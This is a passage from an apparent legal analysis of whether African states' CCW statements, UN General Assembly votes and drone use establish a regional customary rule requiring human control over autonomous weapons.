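Algeria spoke only for African parties to the CCW and did not name them. Lists of participants and co-sponsors from 2018 to 2026 identify at least twelve: the eight that attended in April 2018, and Cameroon, Lesotho, Malawi and Mozambique. The full number is probably about two dozen. Automated Decision Research counted 26 countries that backed negotiations for the first time in March 2026, and the Group's statement accounted for some of them. If the Group had about two dozen members, about half or more of Africa's fifty-four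 states were outside it.

Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, is the most important absentee. It has signed the CCW but told the August meeting that it is "not yet" a party. It associated itself with Algeria's statement, so the position can still be attributed to it. Egypt and Ghana, which had both called for a ban by 2018, have no similar link to the statement. The Group's membership also seems to have varied, since Nigeria spoke for it at the 2021 Review Conference, which would have been unlikely if only parties had belonged.

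### National positions and Brazil's joint statements

South Africa supported Algeria's statement and then proposed adding "positively" to the draft's description of an autonomous weapon, so that it would cover systems that can "positively identify" a target. It argued that the word would add certainty and reliability and make it easier to determine who is accountable.

The aim is reasonable, but the word would have been in the wrong place, because the description determines which weapons the rules cover. The rules might then not have covered a system that attacked without being able to identify its target positively. Positive identification would have been a safeguard if it had been a condition for using a weapon. South Africa did not claim that existing law required positive identification.

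Nigeria's own statement was more detailed than the Group's. Nigeria welcomed the draft's affirmation that human judgement and control are "indispensable to ensuring compliance with international law". It also listed the safeguards it considered essential, including limits on targets, timely deactivation, legal reviews and investigations of possible violations. In 2021 Nigeria had demanded a prohibition, but it now wanted negotiations "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument.

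Few African states joined Brazil's two statements in favour of negotiating from the draft. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) had the support of 39 parties and three observers, of which only Lesotho, Malawi and Sierra Leone were African. The supporting states noted "growing convergence" around human judgement and control as a key principle, which describes a trend in opinion rather than a rule already in force.

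Brazil read an updated statement on 31 August 2026. The statement's African supporters were Cameroon, Lesotho, Mozambique and Sierra Leone, with Nigeria as an observer. Brazil did not name Malawi this time, though more states signed later, bringing the total to 47. The supporters attached special importance to "the centrality of the human element" in the draft. Most of them were European or Latin American, so the African states among them accepted the same text for the same reasons as Germany or Peru.

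### The September report and the November conference

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Türkiye and the United States both gave the agreed phrase as "control and human judgment". The chair described this as a requirement for ensuring compliance with the law of armed conflict when he presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* contains the committee's transcript. Italy said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly".

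The December 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the final word order, "human" describes only the judgement. The United Kingdom had supported this order on 31 August, reasoning that people exercise judgement while states put measures in place to control their systems. The new phrase also does not include the exact term "human control", which the United States had refused in March.

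The African Group had asked that late changes not weaken the core of the draft. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France listed other subjects that still needed work, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The African parties joined a consensus on a text that contained less than Algeria had asked for.

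Türkiye made the most explicit statement about the text's legal status shortly before the GGE adopted the report. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing law of armed conflict. It read "must" as reflecting each state's existing obligations, and did not accept these provisions as settled customary international law. On 31 August it had already said that most of the obligations under discussion did not meet the test for customary law.

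An outside state's objection cannot defeat a custom among African states, but it gave African parties a reason to record a different view if they had one. When South Africa discussed the report at the preparatory committee, it praised the consensus and did not address the legal status of the wording. It wanted "a clear negotiating mandate" from the Review Conference and warned against moving the subject outside the CCW.

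The Review Conference did not provide that mandate. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that on 21 November the conference gave the GGE two more years, until 2028, to "elaborate" a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Halfway through the week, campaigners had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

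Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. No African state joined them, although the African Group had asked for a negotiating mandate less than three months earlier. The Associated Press report quotes no African delegate. Any African party could have blocked the weaker decision, but none did. Their failure to block it is not evidence against an existing duty, because the new mandate concerns only a future text.

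## African votes at the UN General Assembly and the conduct of African armed forces

General Assembly votes are open to all fifty-four African states, including those that never joined the CCW. The Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025, and its First Committee approved a fourth in October 2026.

| Resolution | World vote (for–against–abstaining) | African states for | Against | Abstaining | Absent |
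|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 152–4–11 | 24 to 50 | 1 (Mali) | 3 (Madagascar, Niger, South Sudan) | 0 to 26 |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | 166–3–15 | 45 to 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 9 |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | 164–6–7 | 49 | 1 (Burundi) | 0 | 4 (Eswatini, Madagascar, São Tomé and Príncipe, South Sudan) |
| 2026 text (First Committee, October) | 163 for | – | – | – | – |

The ranges follow from the number of UN members that missed each vote. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows that 26 members missed the 2023 vote. Nine missed the 2024 vote, so at least 45 African states must have voted for that resolution.

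The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The plenary has probably voted since then, because it adopted another First Committee text, a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, on 4 December, Beijing time (万 and 曹, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, Xinhua), and in 2025 it dealt with the committee's texts in a single meeting. The final total may differ from 163, since support fell by twelve votes between committee and plenary in 2023 and rose by five in 2024 and eight in 2025.

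### Absence and dissent

In the 2025 vote, 49 of the 54 African states voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists all six states that voted against, including Burundi, and all seven that abstained, none of them African. Eswatini, Madagascar, São Tomé and Príncipe and South Sudan are on neither list, so they did not vote.

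A state can miss a vote because its small mission has nobody free that morning, or because it has lost its voting rights over unpaid dues. Eswatini's absence looks accidental. It was missing from the yes votes in committee in November 2024 but voted yes in the plenary a month later, as did Botswana, the Central African Republic and Congo, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. São Tomé and Príncipe has never opposed one of these resolutions or abstained on one in the plenary.

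The positions of Madagascar and South Sudan are less clear, because both abstained in 2023. Neither abstained in 2024, so they may have dropped their doubts or stayed away from the vote. This makes little difference to a regional custom, because absence counts as neither acceptance nor objection.

Burundi opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons. On the same day it also opposed resolutions on military AI in general and on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which suggests that it objected more broadly to UN texts on the subject. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Burundi among the states that explained their votes on autonomous weapons. Liberia, which voted yes, is the only African state on that list. Liberia also appears as a speaker on the Arms Trade Treaty, ammunition, landmines, small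 arms and the CCW, so it probably gave one speech covering all conventional weapons.

*First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (United Nations, 2023) records that Mali and Niger voted against the 2023 draft in the First Committee. In the plenary vote seven weeks later, Mali again voted against the text and Niger abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Their military governments were then drawing closer to Russia, which also voted against. That may explain their votes in the committee, but if so, Russia's influence did not last. Russia also opposed the 2024 and 2025 resolutions, while Mali and Niger voted neither for nor against in 2024 and voted in favour in 2025.

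African opposition was small and mostly temporary. An advocate of an African rule could reasonably argue that Mali and Niger dropped their opposition and that Burundi is one state out of fifty-four, so the rule might bind the others. But this argument holds only if the states that voted yes were accepting a rule, which depends on the text they voted for.

### The African sponsors

Very few African governments have sponsored the resolutions, a step that takes more commitment than voting for them. Cape Verde and Sierra Leone were the only African states among the 43 co-sponsors of the first resolution, which Austria put forward, according to the list in Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). They were also the only African co-sponsors in 2025, according to the list published with the group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous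 weapons* (2025).

The Freetown conference took place between those two votes. The delegates promised to advance common positions and support a treaty, but a year and a half later no other West African state had co-sponsored the resolution.

A note in the UN library's catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) adds Eritrea as a sponsor. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the note also lists Russia, which voted against the resolution, and China, which abstained. The note probably belongs to a different text.

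### What a yes vote endorsed

A UN General Assembly resolution has a preamble, which gives background and reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly decides or asks for something. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) mentions humans only in its preamble, which stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". This role is meant to ensure responsibility and accountability, and to enable states to comply with international law.

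This wording is weaker than the language African states have used elsewhere. The Assembly does not mention control or say what the human role must be, so governments with very different ideas of that role could vote for the sentence.

The voting on separate paragraphs supports this reading. The United States, Russia and Iran asked for votes on parts of the 2025 text, and the Assembly voted separately on eleven paragraphs, but not on the one about the role of humans. The paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty drew three votes against and fourteen abstentions, and the one on future negotiations drew five votes against and fourteen abstentions. Opponents of the resolution evidently objected more to a possible treaty than to the paragraph on the role of humans. If they had thought that paragraph recognised a legal duty of human control, they would have had good reason to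 contest it.

Two other preambular paragraphs do concern existing law. In one, the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons. In the other, it reaffirms that states must not use any weapon they cannot use in compliance with the law of armed conflict. That obligation leaves open whether an army can comply without human control.

The operative paragraphs deal with future talks and set no rules on what armed forces may do with weapons. The Assembly encourages further exchanges, stresses the need to address the challenges within the CCW, and calls on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It also puts the subject on the next year's agenda.

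The Assembly's wording on the role of humans in the use of force became slightly stronger between 2023, when it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the subject, and 2025, when it stressed the importance of that role. Its wording on a treaty weakened. In 2024 the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations, in the passage quoted by Human Rights Watch (2024), and in 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them. A larger majority for the 2026 text would add evidence of a duty only if its sponsors had gone from stressing the importance of humans to including an obligation to keep them in control.

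The Assembly was much more direct in its 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems. It demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over them until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, though this demand is not a statement of existing law. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. The autonomous weapons resolution, which asked for less, received 46 more votes in favour.

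Explanations of vote could have supplied what the text lacked. Egypt, one of the continent's larger military powers, came closest in 2023, when it told the First Committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. Egypt did not say whether this requirement was legal or ethical, and ruling out only "full control" would still allow a good deal of delegation.

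The African states that voted yes therefore endorsed a modest text that expressed a preference for later negotiations. The CCW parties agreed to even less. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes the former UN nuclear official Tariq Rauf, who said the November conference avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence.

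### Is the African vote different?

In 2025, 49 of the 54 African states voted yes (91 per cent), compared with 115 of the 139 other UN members (83 per cent). Excluding absent states, the figures are 98 and 91 per cent.

The gap is small, and it did not exist in 2023. African states accounted for four of that year's fifteen votes against or abstentions (27 per cent) and 28 per cent of the UN's members, so they withheld support about as often as other states. In 2025 Latin America and the Caribbean voted much like Africa, with only Argentina and Nicaragua out of thirty-three states opposing the resolution or abstaining.

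Much of the difference comes from which states abstain in other regions. In 2024 the abstainers included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which all see Russia as a threat, and China, India, Israel and Türkiye, which have large arms industries. Few African governments have either reason to abstain. An African state's vote for an Austrian text, alongside 115 other governments, does not show that African states accepted a rule among themselves.

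### Armed drones and loitering munitions

African armies have bought many armed drones in recent years. Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali, Morocco, Niger, Nigeria and Togo have all acquired the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which can stay in the air for about a day and carries small guided bombs. It can take off, navigate and land largely by itself, but a crew on the ground watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon. It is therefore not an autonomous weapons system under the usual definition.

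These purchases are consistent with human control, but they do not show that any army turned down a more autonomous weapon because the law forbade it. The armies bought what was affordable and on sale, though an advocate of an African rule might still count the purchases as practice in its favour. Mali bought TB2s before it opposed the 2023 resolution, and it bought the Akıncı, a larger Turkish armed drone, before it supported the 2025 resolution, so its change of vote had no visible effect on the kind of weapon it wanted.

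On 3 December 2023, a Nigerian army drone bombed a crowd at a religious festival in the village of Tudun Biri, killing at least 85 people. The army said that it had mistaken the gathering for an insurgent one, and later announced that two officers would face a court martial. People had made the decision to strike and the army treated them as answerable for it, which is consistent with a duty to keep humans responsible for attacks. The case doesn't show that Nigeria thought the law required a human to make the decision, because nobody had proposed leaving it to the drone.

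Loitering munitions are harder to classify. They circle over an area, then dive onto a target and explode. With some models an operator chooses the target on a screen, others can home in on a radar signal without further instructions, and a few can do both. Morocco has reportedly bought the Israeli Harop, which can attack radars and also lets an operator select or call off a target. Such a sale shows what an army could do, but whether a person stays in control depends on the army's settings and orders, which armies rarely publish.

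African companies also make such weapons. Paramount, a South African arms manufacturer, presented a loitering munition called the N-Raven in 2021 and advertised its ability to fly in swarms. The ability to coordinate flight does not mean that the weapon chooses whom to attack, and a company's advertising is not state practice. The N-Raven would become relevant if the South African government bought it or licensed its export, and explained what human control the government required.

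### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous alleged use of an autonomous weapon was in Libya in 2020, when forces of the UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander based in the east. A UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported in March 2021 that drones and loitering munitions had pursued Haftar's retreating convoys. One of the weapons it named was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge.

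The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system. It wrote that such systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between the operator and the munition. Many journalists concluded that a machine had hunted down people on its own for the first time.

The panel's wording does not establish that. The panel wrote that the convoys had been "remotely engaged", which suggests an operator, and it listed the Kargu-2 with other drones without saying which weapon had hit what. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. "Programmed to attack" may describe what the weapon could do or the mode its users flew it in that day. The manufacturer, STM, denied the autonomous reading and said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button.

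It is also unclear who carried out the attack. If Libyan government troops launched the weapon in an autonomous mode, an African state broke the supposed rule before most of its neighbours had voted on the subject. If Turkish personnel launched it, the attack provides little evidence about African practice, and if an operator chose each target, it does not contradict the rule. Libya voted for the 2025 resolution, and could easily have done so in any of these cases.

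### Drones in Sudan

Sudan's army has fought the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023, and both sides use armed drones. Deen quotes a November 2026 UN statement on attacks that reportedly killed at least 19 people, including 10 children, in West Darfur, South Darfur and North Kordofan over one weekend. The previous month, a Sudanese official said a single drone attack had killed more than 150 people.

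Deen writes of drones as the main example of autonomous weapons in use. But the UN statement describes the victims, not how the weapons were guided, and a remotely piloted drone can kill just as many people. It is also unclear from the quoted passages who launched the attacks, which matters because only the conduct of states creates customary law. If the Rapid Support Forces had an autonomous weapon, that would realise one of the main fears West African delegates expressed in Freetown, but their use of it would not count as Sudan's practice.

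Sudan voted for the 2025 resolution. If its army used autonomous weapons without human control, that would weaken any legal meaning given to the vote. An army that attacks civilians with remotely piloted drones violates a different rule, the ban on targeting civilians.

### Doctrine, law and weapons reviews

Military manuals and national laws would be better evidence than weapons sales, because they set out what a government requires of its own soldiers. No African government is known to have published a military doctrine or a statute that requires human control over autonomous weapons.

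Most African states have a duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether international law would forbid the use of any weapon it develops or acquires. This covers imports, so an army that buys a loitering munition abroad should review it before using it. A review that rejected a weapon because no person could control its attacks, or approved one only if an operator confirmed every target, would be close to ideal evidence that a state requires human control in practice. No African state is known to have published such a review, though armies often keep their reviews secret.

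Liberia, Malawi and Morocco have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. The declaration calls for legal reviews and for "appropriate care" by the people who develop and use these systems. It is not binding and does not require human control over each attack.
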